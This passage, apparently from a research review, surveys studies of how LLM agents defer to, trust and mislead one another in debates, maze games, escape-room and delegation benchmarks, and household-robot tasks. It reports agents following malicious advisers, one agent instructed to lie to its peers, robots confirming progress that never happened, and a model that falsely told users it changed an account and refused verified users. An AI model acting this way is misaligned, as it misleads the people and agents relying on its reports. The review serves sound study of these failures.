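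Conversational norms can also make an agent look more deferential than it is. GPT-4.1 told Gemini that Gemini's correction was right, then repeated its own conflicting report. Politeness could explain the agreement, but it can't excuse an agent for hiding the conflict, because cooperative speakers are supposed to reveal such conflicts as soon as they can. Researchers need to look at what the agent does next to distinguish politeness from deference.

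Davidson and colleagues saw two other habits that could be mistaken for deference. Pairs of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing a new one. The model o3 normally begins by describing its whole map, but when a weaker partner wrote first and planned only one move at a time, o3 partly copied that style. People, too, adopt each other's ways of speaking in conversation. An agent that imitates its partner's format may also repeat its partner's mistakes without judging whether the claims are true.

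### Debates in which agents abandon correct answers

Most figures on agents deferring to each other come from multi-agent debate, where several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again.

In debate, unlike in the maze, all the agents see the same question. Any of them can check a peer's answer by working through the problem, and none can claim to have seen something the others haven't, so it is harder to excuse an agent that abandons a correct answer. But a debating agent's answer rests on reasoning that could contain a mistake, whereas a maze agent can reread a symbol on its map. Rates from one setting may therefore not apply to the other.

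Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. After two rounds of debate, the majority answer was less accurate than before in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, although several of the changes were small. On general knowledge, a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%, one of the largest losses.

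Agents more often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one than the reverse. That comparison can mislead, because a group that starts with mostly correct answers has more opportunities to switch to wrong ones. Agents were also most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it. This could be social pressure, but disagreement from two peers is also evidence that an answer is wrong.

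Wynn and colleagues then told the agents to maximize their total payoff, with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Switches from correct to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they became more frequent. This counts against the idea that agents know the right answer and give it up to be agreeable, since the payoff gave them a reason to keep it. An agent convinced by bad reasoning would still switch, because it would expect the new answer to earn the payoff. But a strong habit of agreeing might also persist despite the instruction. The researchers conclude that sycophancy alone cannot explain the failures.

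Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added controls to separate the effect of what peers wrote from the effect of being asked to revise. They ran groups of ten identical agents for three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent received its peers' answers and reasoning. In one control, agents revised their answers without seeing their peers' work. In the other, they received peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding information about the question. One test used mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and the other covered subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

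| Model and test | Accuracy when revising alone | Accuracy with unrelated reasoning | Accuracy with peers' reasoning | Correct answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers fixed in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
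| Qwen2.5-7B, college subjects | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, college subjects | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, college subjects | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

The most dramatic result, that Ministral abandoned 70% of its correct answers in mathematics, has little to do with deference. Its agents agreed with each other less after debating than after revising alone, and they adopted the group's most common answer only 26.5% of the time. Unrelated reasoning alone lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, which is 17 of the 27.6 points that Ministral lost in the debate. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from extra text that disrupted the model's reasoning.

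Qwen fits the idea of conformity better. On the college subjects, unrelated reasoning lowered its accuracy by less than two points, while relevant reasoning from peers lowered it by another 4.3. Its agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, but Bertalanič and Fortuna count this as sycophancy whether that answer was right or wrong, so the figure includes sensible revisions. Qwen agents also corrected a higher percentage of their wrong answers than they abandoned of their correct ones. For Llama, the results of debate did not differ significantly from those of revising alone. All three models are small, and larger ones may resist better.

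Yao and colleagues make the strongest case that sycophancy drives these failures. They tested larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, over five rounds. When two Llama agents disagreed about a commonsense question and at least one was right, they failed to settle on the correct answer 86.36% of the time. (Cases in which they never agreed are part of this figure, so it overstates how often an agent gave in.)

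They also had another model, GPT-5-mini, score how sycophantic each agent was. Agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902, where 1 would be perfect. However, they told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that switches to a peer's wrong answer will usually fit that description, so the two measures partly capture the same behavior. It would be more informative to give the same kind of score to agents that switched from a wrong answer to a correct one. If their scores were just as high, the score would mainly be measuring whether an agent changed its answer.

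In another experiment, Yao and colleagues gave the agents one of eight personalities, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that maximizes agreement. Pairs of Qwen agents were least accurate on the commonsense questions when both were peacemakers, but accuracy across all combinations ranged from 81.98% to 83.87%. Instructions to be agreeable can therefore do harm, but the effect on these pairs was small.

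### Partners that look like users

If an agent does defer because of a tendency to agree, that tendency might apply to anyone it talks to or only to users. An agent that tends to agree only with users could still defer to its partner if the partner's messages reach it as user messages. Its deference would then result partly from how developers connect agents, and delivering the messages in another format might remove it.

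Davidson and colleagues explain in an appendix that developers have limited options for presenting a partner's messages to a model. Some popular interfaces accept only one system message, either at the start of the conversation or outside it, so developers can't use the system role for a partner that writes repeatedly. Many also reject two assistant messages in a row, or a conversation that begins with an assistant message. The researchers therefore had to choose among plain user messages, a transcript and user messages with prefixes.

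Presenting the partner's messages as plain user messages would have encouraged agreement. It would also have required an invented opening, so one agent's history would have included a message attributed to it that it never wrote. With prefixes, the first message contains the task instructions and is marked as the user's. Software then swaps the labels whenever it passes the dialogue between agents, so one agent's assistant messages become the other's user messages, with a prefix for "other agent."

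Some models were less flexible than others in how system messages could be used, so the explanation of the prefixes may not have worked equally well for all of them. Because Davidson and colleagues used this format throughout the game, we can't tell from the results how much the user's role contributed to the agents' deference.

One result from Shapira and colleagues suggests that the role may matter less than the content. A wrong answer was especially persuasive when a lookup tool returned it, but for most models it was nearly as persuasive when a user reported that the tool had returned it. The models seemed to respond mainly to the idea that someone had looked up the answer, not to whether it came from the tool or the user. However, this experiment did not include a partner agent.

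*Not Just RLHF* (2026) contains a better template for testing roles. Its prompts present wrong answers and supporting arguments from three other models in several ways. One names the models in a user message, another calls their answers anonymous perspectives, and a third puts them in assistant messages, so that they appear to be the tested model's own earlier output. Comparing the effects of identical claims under different labels would show how much the role contributes to deference. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) takes a related approach by removing the labels that distinguish an agent's own answers from its peers'. This helps to separate a bias toward peers from a bias toward the agent's own earlier answers.

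It is also unclear whether different forms of sycophancy share one mechanism. When Shapira and colleagues removed the weights linked to sycophancy about facts, they found no consistent reduction in excessive praise for users' work or excessive support for their moral views. An agent that accepts a false report about a maze might share a mechanism with a model that accepts a user's false belief, but have little in common with one that flatters a user's poem.

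### An experiment to separate the explanations

The maze transcripts show that some agents have evidence against the claims they accept. There is also good evidence that models can register a problem without mentioning it, but researchers have not shown this for a specific conflict between an agent's own observation and its partner's report. The evidence mostly suggests that agents defer out of credulity, though some models show signs of a pull toward agreement. Researchers have not tested whether any such pull is the same one that models show toward users.

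An experiment could address all of this with the kitchen images or the maze. Before the partner writes anything, a separate copy of the agent would report what it sees and how sure it is. The partner would then make a claim that conflicts with that report. The experimenters would vary the partner's stated error rate and present the claim, with the same wording, as a user message, a tool result or part of a transcript. In some trials, the partner would only ask, "Are you sure?"

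In other trials the partner would be right. Only these trials can distinguish independence, which means judging each claim on its merits, from anticonformity, which means refusing to change position. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) draws on this old distinction from psychology.

After the agent replied and acted, another copy would read the dialogue and report again what it saw, this time to a private grader. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses a similar measure for models that reason about images. It tracks how a model's description of an image shifts under pressure, separately from its final answer. Each explanation predicts a different result:

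| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Misperception | The agent's reading is already wrong before its partner writes |
| Low confidence | The agent gives way mainly when it was unsure of its reading |
| Reasonable updating | The agent gives way about as often as the partner's error rate warrants |
| Credulity | The agent gives way too often to specific claims, in whatever form they arrive |
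| Conversational norms | The agent's reply sounds agreeable, but its next move follows its own reading |
| Pull toward agreement | The agent acts on its partner's claim while still reporting its own reading in private, and often gives way to "Are you sure?" |
| Habit toward users | The same words have more effect as a user message than in another form |

Deference would most clearly resemble the sycophancy that models show toward users if an agent started with a correct and confident reading, acted against it to agree with its partner, and did so most often when the partner's messages were presented as coming from a user. An agent that sincerely changed its mind under pressure would be harder to classify, because its private report would change too. The best evidence in those cases would be its response to "Are you sure?", because that question gives it almost no reason to change its mind.

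## Whether trust follows a partner's reliability

Shapira and colleagues found that models give more weight to a source with a better record. But an agent can adjust its trust in the right direction and still trust a reliable partner too little or an unreliable one too much.

### What agents leave unchecked

If an agent has to pay to check a partner's work, leaving that work unchecked is a sign of trust. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses this idea in an escape-room game for four agents. Each agent has its own arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one agent volunteers a password made of all four answers. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself. It can pay one coin to open and solve a puzzle, or rely on its teammates. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates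 one agent at random.

The same model played three of the agents. A script played the fourth, called D, so Chen could decide when D was wrong. The agents carried a summary from one game to the next, and Chen compared them with copies of the model with no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, D wrong only in the first game |
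|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. That alone doesn't prove that they trusted D, because they may have learned that nobody in this game makes many mistakes. The last column is a better test. A single early mistake by D almost tripled GPT-5.1's later checks and wiped out Gemini 3.1 Pro's reduction, but it made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's total. (The game never announces D's mistakes. Agents have to infer them from conflicting endorsements or a failed password, so some may have missed this one.)

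The models also differed in whom they checked. After D's mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7% when it had no memory. The two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team. When D failed twice in a row, however, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D. When the same two failures came four games apart, that share was 24%, about the same as for a partner that had never failed. A run of failures may suggest a lasting problem, but the spaced failures included a more recent one, which should also count as a reason to check D.

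Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checks, yet its agents survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. 99% of their deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password. The game is designed to penalize delay, and indecision was the main cause of death for every model, but this result still shows how an agent can lose by checking too much.

### A benchmark with a known best answer

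Chen's game can't show how many checks would have been right. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a program can compute this exactly. In each one, a model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or do without it. The scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, such as settling conflicting advice and delegating jobs. Every prompt states the relevant probabilities and costs, so the program can work through all possible choices and outcomes to find the cheapest policy:

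```
Q(h, a) = expected cost of a now + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)
V(h)    = the lowest Q(h, a) among the available actions
```

Here h is everything that has happened so far, a is an action, and o is the feedback that might follow it. The full cost of an action is its fee, plus the expected loss from any mistakes, plus the average future cost if the agent chooses as well as possible from then on. This extends the earlier calculation of a question's value to cover a series of decisions.

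In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs: a small job of type X, a job of type Y, and a large job of type X. For each, the model either delegates for free and sees whether the partner succeeds, or pays for a backup that always works but gives no information about the partner. A failure costs 4, 8 or 12, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which is then equally likely to be good or bad.

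If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5% under Bayes' rule. The software change lowers this to 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of completing the last job. Delegating that job then has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, slightly less than the backup costs. If the partner fails at the first job, the expected cost of delegating the last one is 5.88, so the model should pay for the backup. What happens with Y should make no difference, because the partner's abilities at X and Y are independent.

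Delegating is the best first move, with an expected total cost of 6.63, compared with 7.54 for the backup. Of the 0.91 difference, 0.68 is saved on the first job itself, and 0.23 is the value of seeing how the partner does.

Chu and Huang tested seven models:

| Model | All three decisions correct | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
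| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfect, getting all three decisions right in 314 scenarios. The scores of DeepSeek and Qwen understate their judgment, because an unreadable answer ended the scenario and counted as an error. Based on the number of decisions they never reached, this must have happened in at least 41 of DeepSeek's 72 failed scenarios and 49 of Qwen's 141. DeepSeek came second when the models were ranked by the losses their mistakes would cause.

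### Checks that cost more than they save

The last two columns come from 74 scenarios in which the model could start by paying to test one of two partners. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of them. In one of the other 32, an archive team could test a junior source for 0.30. The result would lower the cost of later decisions by only 0.046 on average, so buying the test raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test.

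Of the 108 needless tests that the models bought, 61 would not have reduced later costs, because no result could have changed what the model should do next.

In 107 of these 108 cases, the models tested the partner that was certain to stay on the team. This made some sense, since information about a partner that might leave could soon be useless, but the models didn't compare the benefit of testing with the fee.

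These counts measure how often models checked too much, not the extra cost, which was about 2.5% in the archive example. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test nearly every time, whether or not it was useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 bought 21 needless tests but also skipped eight useful ones, so a general preference for checking does not explain its mistakes.

Some models also passed up chances to learn how reliable a partner was while doing their ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, they could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers at once. Reserving both was slightly cheaper at first (1.837 against 1.860), but it would reveal only that at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was reliable, which reduced the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios with this structure, GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the more informative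 option, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

For seven of these scenarios, Chu and Huang had a matching version in which the model could buy similar information as an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven but made the best choice in none of the original versions. It seems to look for information about a partner mainly when one of the options is called a test or an audit.

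### The right direction, the wrong amount

Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories to test separately whether a model notices evidence and whether it acts on that evidence well. The two histories in a pair differ in what the partner has done or how the partner works, and the model makes one decision after each. The best decision differs between the two histories in 31 of the pairs and is the same in the other five.

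Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed their decisions exactly when they should have in all 36 pairs, but they chose the best action in both halves of only 35, 31 and 34 pairs, respectively. In one pair, the model chooses a partner's contract. After good work, it should keep the default contract, and after poor work, it should switch to a more expensive one that rewards performance. Gemini and Sonnet trusted the partner less after poor work, but they bought more protection than they needed in both cases, choosing the performance contract after good work and an even safer guaranteed contract after poor work.

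One possible explanation is that models misjudge how reliable the partner is. Chu and Huang tested this on 24 scenarios by giving the models the exact probabilities that follow from the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. These numbers are small, and each model ran only once, so some decisions might have changed anyway. But if poor estimates were the main problem, correct ones should have helped more.

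These tasks are easier than judging a partner in open dialogue. The models read the probabilities and costs in the prompt, chose from a short list of actions, and received feedback they could trust. An agent in the maze has to estimate its partner's error rate from a few messages, notice for itself that two reports conflict, and think of a useful question, because testing the partner is not a listed option. GPT-5.6 Sol's results therefore show that a model can calculate how much to rely on a partner, but not that it would do so during a conversation.

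### Corrections and manipulation

Often an agent has no track record for its partner and must judge a claim by its content. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether models change their answers more readily when the user challenging them is right. They had seven models answer each question several times and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way every time. A simulated user then pushed the model toward a wrong answer if it had been right, or toward the right answer if it had been wrong.

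Depending on the condition, the user simply disagreed, claimed to be an expert, repeated themselves, or cited a textbook the model could not look up, but they never gave an argument. The wording was the same whether the user was right or wrong, except that the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented otherwise.

A model that gives way less often may be more discerning, or just more stubborn. Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates the two:

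```
sensitivity:  d' = z(H) − z(F)
bias:         c  = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]
```

H is how often the model gives way when the user is right, and F is how often it does so when the user is wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity is 0 if the model gives way equally often to both kinds of user, and rises as it gives way more to users who are right than to those who are wrong. Bias is negative if the model tends to give way whether or not the user is right, and positive if it tends to hold firm.

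| Model and type of pressure | Gave way when the user was right | Gave way when the user was wrong | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, claimed expertise | 60.8% | 6.7% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, repetition | 82.6% | 24.7% | 1.61 | −0.13 |
| Ministral 3 8B, claimed expertise | 87.8% | 66.0% | 0.75 | −0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, disagreement | 79.1% | 55.3% | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, cited textbook | 92.7% | 97.3% | −0.45 | −1.66 |

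In the two rows for GPT-6 Luna, repetition made the model abandon almost four times as many correct answers as claimed expertise did. It also made the model accept many more valid corrections, so its sensitivity hardly changed. Repetition mainly made the model more willing to accept a partner's claims, whether right or wrong, so counting only the abandoned answers would wrongly suggest that its judgment was much worse.

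Only GPT-6 Luna and its sibling Luna Pro were good at distinguishing when the user was right from when the user was wrong, with sensitivities of about 1.5 to 1.8. DeepSeek and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B deferred to the user at least 96% of the time in both cases, which is so close to always that the two measures mean little for it.

Citations made five of the seven models readier to give way and four of them worse at discriminating. If anything, citations should have helped models discriminate, because the real textbooks were standard works such as Stewart's *Calculus*, which a model might recognize. But a citation that the model can't look up is itself an uncheckable claim. For DeepSeek, citations removed any sign of discrimination, leaving a sensitivity of −0.45, which is not clearly different from zero. Stronger wording had little effect on most models and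 made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

Sensitivity is a limited measure here because the user was right about one set of questions and wrong about another. A model may hold more firmly to answers it knows well, which are more likely to be correct, and so score well without judging the user's claim. This behavior is still useful, but it would not help an agent that confidently misreads its map.

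In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never made or claimed an unauthorized change in 960 attempts each, including Llama and DeepSeek, which had earlier given up correct answers so easily. Here they had a clear rule and a record showing whether it was met, so a user's claim to be an expert was irrelevant. The smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, gave way to some users who claimed authority. Ministral 3 8B rarely made unauthorized changes, but it refused half of the verified users and told others that it had made a change when it hadn't. Basta and colleagues used only one kind of support request, so the result may not carry over to other rules.

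### Good and bad advisers

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave agents another model, GPT-5, as an adviser. The agents had to find a safe download among real malware sites, choose the best of four listings for an item when one was a scam, or pick the only safe fix for a security flaw in code. GPT-5 had the right answer and instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

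For example, one of the listings for a 1969 car was priced at about half as much as the others. The helpful adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low, while the malicious one called it a bargain. The agent could read all four listings itself, so the adviser had no private information about them.

On average, the six models solved 71.2% of the tasks without advice, 91.1% with a helpful adviser and 30.6% with a malicious one. If we assume that an agent either does what the adviser wants or chooses as well as it would alone, then agents followed the helpful adviser roughly 69% of the time and the malicious one about 57% of the time. By this estimate, they barely distinguished between the two. Models that did better alone were not significantly better at resisting bad advice.

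Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the adviser's recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice, and all six models rated helpful advice higher. The researchers conclude that the models can evaluate advice but trust it naively.

This is probably right in general, but average ratings may overstate how discerning the models are in individual cases. On the malware task, helpful advice received an average rating of only 0.05, so the models were often unsure about good steps too. Asking a model for a rating also prompts it to examine advice it might not otherwise examine. The figures for individual models are imprecise because there were only four download tasks, ten sets of listings and ten coding tasks.

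### When someone else sets the level of trust

In all of these experiments, the model had to decide how far to trust someone, but developers can also set trust in advance. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) did this in *Where Reliability Lives*, using a simulated mining settlement. The five agents followed fixed rules and were not language models. Each kept a store of beliefs and had a number that determined whether it accepted testimony from an outside source.

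The source told all five agents the same lie about ore that had never existed. With trust set to +0.6, every agent stored the claim as a belief and acted on it, which led to between 837 and 961 futile actions per run over a simulated week. When the claim bypassed the trust setting, there were between 884 and 992 futile actions per run. With trust set to −0.5, the agents rejected the claim and took no futile actions based on it.

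The source's actual reliability did not affect any of this. Marsden and colleagues describe positive trust as "a threshold, not a truth filter," and the setting of −0.5 would have kept out true reports as effectively as false ones. When trust is a fixed number like this, it follows reliability only if someone measures the source's reliability and keeps the number up to date.

The number of futile actions was also high partly because the agents were too simple to learn from a refusal. The simulation checked every action against the state of its world and refused all 5,455 attempts based on the lie. In another test, the agents tried about 41 times per run to use a resource that was already reserved, while a language model in their place tried only one to three times. A language model that believed the lie might therefore have given up much sooner.

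### Failing to discriminate or failing to act on it

Models that can't tell good reports from bad ones need better information or better judgment, while models that can tell but don't act on it may only need to be made to use what they already know. The evidence points to both problems, but in different models and situations.

Qwen3.8 27B is the clearest case of a model that can tell helpful advice from malicious advice but still acts badly. In Robinson and colleagues' tests, it rated malicious advice −0.49 on average and helpful advice +0.43, yet a malicious adviser cut its success rate from 72% to 28%. When Chu and Huang spelled out the probabilities and costs, it made the best choice in about 82% of the decisions it reached. The tasks are very different, but these results suggest that Qwen doesn't fully use its ability to judge a partner when someone simply gives it advice.

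Small models show a similar pattern. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B on tasks where the model sees answers from two peers and a history of five earlier questions, on which one peer was always right and the other always wrong. They then swapped the peers' roles, so that the reliable peer gave a wrong answer and the unreliable one a right answer. On programming questions for which the peers explained their reasoning, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 89.2% for Qwen and from 83.8% to 85.1% for Llama, whereas a model that relied on the record should have done much worse.

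The models had evidently learned to judge the answers instead of the peers. This works as long as one of the answers is right. When both peers were wrong, Qwen's accuracy on the same questions fell to 32.4% and Llama's to 20.3%, below the 63.5% and 43.2% they reached after training without peers.

However, these models could use the record when they had to assess it separately. Zhou and colleagues had the untrained versions describe each peer's reliability before seeing the new question. On programming questions with answers but no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7% for Qwen and from 37.8% to 63.5% for Llama. The prompt included the history either way, so the models had been neglecting information they could use.

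The results of Basta and colleagues are harder to interpret because they calculated sensitivity from the models' behavior. Low sensitivity could mean that DeepSeek-V3.2 couldn't tell who was right, or that it could tell but accepted the user's claim anyway. The models in the study had also repeatedly given the same wrong answer to every question on which the user was right. Since the user offered no argument, the models may have had no way to recognize the correction, and it would be unfair to expect them to distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones well.

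A maze agent also has nothing to judge a report by when its partner describes a cell the agent can't see, so accepting a false report there is weak evidence that the agent is bad at telling true reports from false ones. When the report contradicts the agent's own map, as in the grok-3 dialogue, the agent has evidence against the report, and if it accepts the report anyway, it more likely failed to use that evidence.

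## How false reports arise and spread in a team

An agent that believes its partner too readily causes harm only when the partner is wrong. How much harm depends on how often the partner's reports are false and how many other agents repeat them before anyone checks. An agent can also make a false report without lying. In the grok-3 exchange, an agent listed a cell as open although its map showed only a question mark there.

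### Robots that mention things they haven't seen

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) looked for ungrounded messages of this kind in PARTNR, a benchmark in which two simulated robots do household chores. A language model controls each robot, and the researchers added a text channel between them. The robots start in different rooms, and only one of them can clean, fill or switch on objects, so many tasks require both. Each robot has its own world graph, a record of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen so far, and cannot read the other's.

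The researchers measure how much the two records overlap, with and without the things each robot has only heard about from its partner:

```
observation convergence = things both have seen / things either has seen
belief convergence      = the same ratio for things seen or heard about
alignment gap           = belief convergence − observation convergence
```

Suppose robots A and B have each seen 10 things, six of them the same. Together they have seen 14, so observation convergence is 6/14, or 43%. If A now mentions three things that only A has seen, the robots have nine of the 14 in common, and belief convergence is 64%. The alignment gap is then +21 percentage points. If A instead mentions six things that neither robot has seen, the measure adds them to B's record but not to A's. The robots then share six of 20 things, so belief convergence is 30% and the gap is −13 points.

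These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with convergence on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Observation convergence | Alignment gap | Gap without references to things neither had seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 70.6% | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Sending a message takes a turn | 52.9% | 0.67 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 0.65 | −0.05 | +0.06 |

The last column shows that messages about things at least one robot had seen brought the two robots' beliefs closer together. References to things neither had seen drove their beliefs apart by more than that, and they made up 60% to 69% of all references. When sending a message used up a turn, only 59 of 511 references (12%) told the partner about something the sender alone had seen.

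However, a message can refer to something unseen without being false, since it may name an object from the instructions that the robots are still looking for. In one successful dialogue, a robot reports that it has put a toy pineapple on a counter, and half of the references in that message count as unseen.

The negative gap also depends on adding a mention to the listener's record but not the speaker's. If the six unseen things in the example went on both records, the robots would share 12 of 20 things, and belief convergence would rise to 60%. So even when the gap is negative, the robots may agree about something that neither has evidence for.

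Messages helped the robots avoid duplicate work. Without them, the robots chose the same action on the same target in 94% of their joint decisions, compared with 1.5% when sending a message took a turn. But the robots completed fewer tasks with messages than without them. Success rates also fell for the other two models tested, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports comparing 80 tasks, and a success rate of 70.6% is impossible with that number (all of Sonnet's rates would fit 51).

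The experiment doesn't prove that ungrounded references caused the failures. Robots that exchanged messages also had fewer observations in common, so some may have failed because they explored too little or stopped too early.

### A kettle that nobody moved

One published dialogue shows how two robots can come to share a false belief. They must move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. In its first message, Robot 0 falsely reports that it has moved the kettle. Robot 1 reports that it couldn't find a kettle in the kitchen, then confirms that the first step is complete.

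That confirmation is understandable, because Robot 1 would expect the kettle to be missing if its partner had moved it. But Robot 0 then reports that it couldn't move the kettle because it doesn't know where it is. The only source for the claim has now contradicted it, so Robot 1 should at least ask what happened. Instead, Robot 1 "corrects" Robot 0 by insisting that the step is already complete, and Robot 0 accepts its own false report.

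Either robot could have checked by looking in the entryway. They skipped the lamp and the backpack, which they couldn't find, and Robot 1 finally reported that it had fetched the kettle and was placing it on a chair. They completed none of the task's requirements, whereas a pair that couldn't exchange messages completed 83% of them. On their conference poster, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe a typical sequence: agents plan around something they haven't seen, confirm progress that never happened, pass on the false belief, and stop before the task is done.

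### Honest agents with bad information

An agent can also mislead its partners by accurately reporting something false that it has read. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied debates among three agents. In some debates, one agent had read a false passage about the question. None of the agents had instructions to deceive.

The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers much more often than the other agents did, so it had more chances to change their minds. Per debate, other agents switched to its answer 0.17 to 0.53 times, depending on the model and the task, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 times for an uninformed peer's answer. In any single disagreement, though, an agent was no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than that of any other dissenting peer.

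Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer more often when it spoke last in each round (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Part of this difference may be a selection effect. When the misinformed agent speaks first, the others hear its answer before stating their own, so those who still disagree are probably harder to persuade.

When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among three agents that had not talked to each other. On moral judgment questions, debate was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded peers who would otherwise have outvoted it.

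### One deceptive witness

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested what happens when an agent lies. They wrote 120 stories in which five characters move an object from place to place, and assigned each character to an agent. Each agent knows only what its character saw or heard. None of the four agents other than the potential liar can work out alone where the object ended up, but together they always have enough evidence to do so.

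In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry and moves to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry:

| Character | What the character saw |
|---|---|
| Ella | The turnip in the pantry at the start, and its move to the box |
| Amelia | The move to the box |
| Mason | The turnip in the pantry at the start, and later its move to the bottle |
| Hannah | The move to the bottle and the move back to the pantry |
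| Lucas | The move back to the pantry |

In every story, two characters see the object's last move. Both report it truthfully in the honest version, but in the deceptive version one of them tries to make the group believe the object ended up somewhere else. Here, Hannah claims that the turnip was later moved back to the bottle. Mason truthfully reports that he last saw it there, so his outdated observation seems to support her.

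The agents exchanged testimony and then held three rounds of discussion, after which each privately named a location or answered "unknown." The researchers ran all the stories with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, using one model for all five agents. These are the final results, excluding the vote of the agent that lied in the deceptive version:

| Result among the other four agents | Everyone honest | One agent lying |
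|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the liar's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No majority for any location | 22.5% | 42.2% |

Grok-4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied, so skill at combining honest reports did not protect it from false ones.

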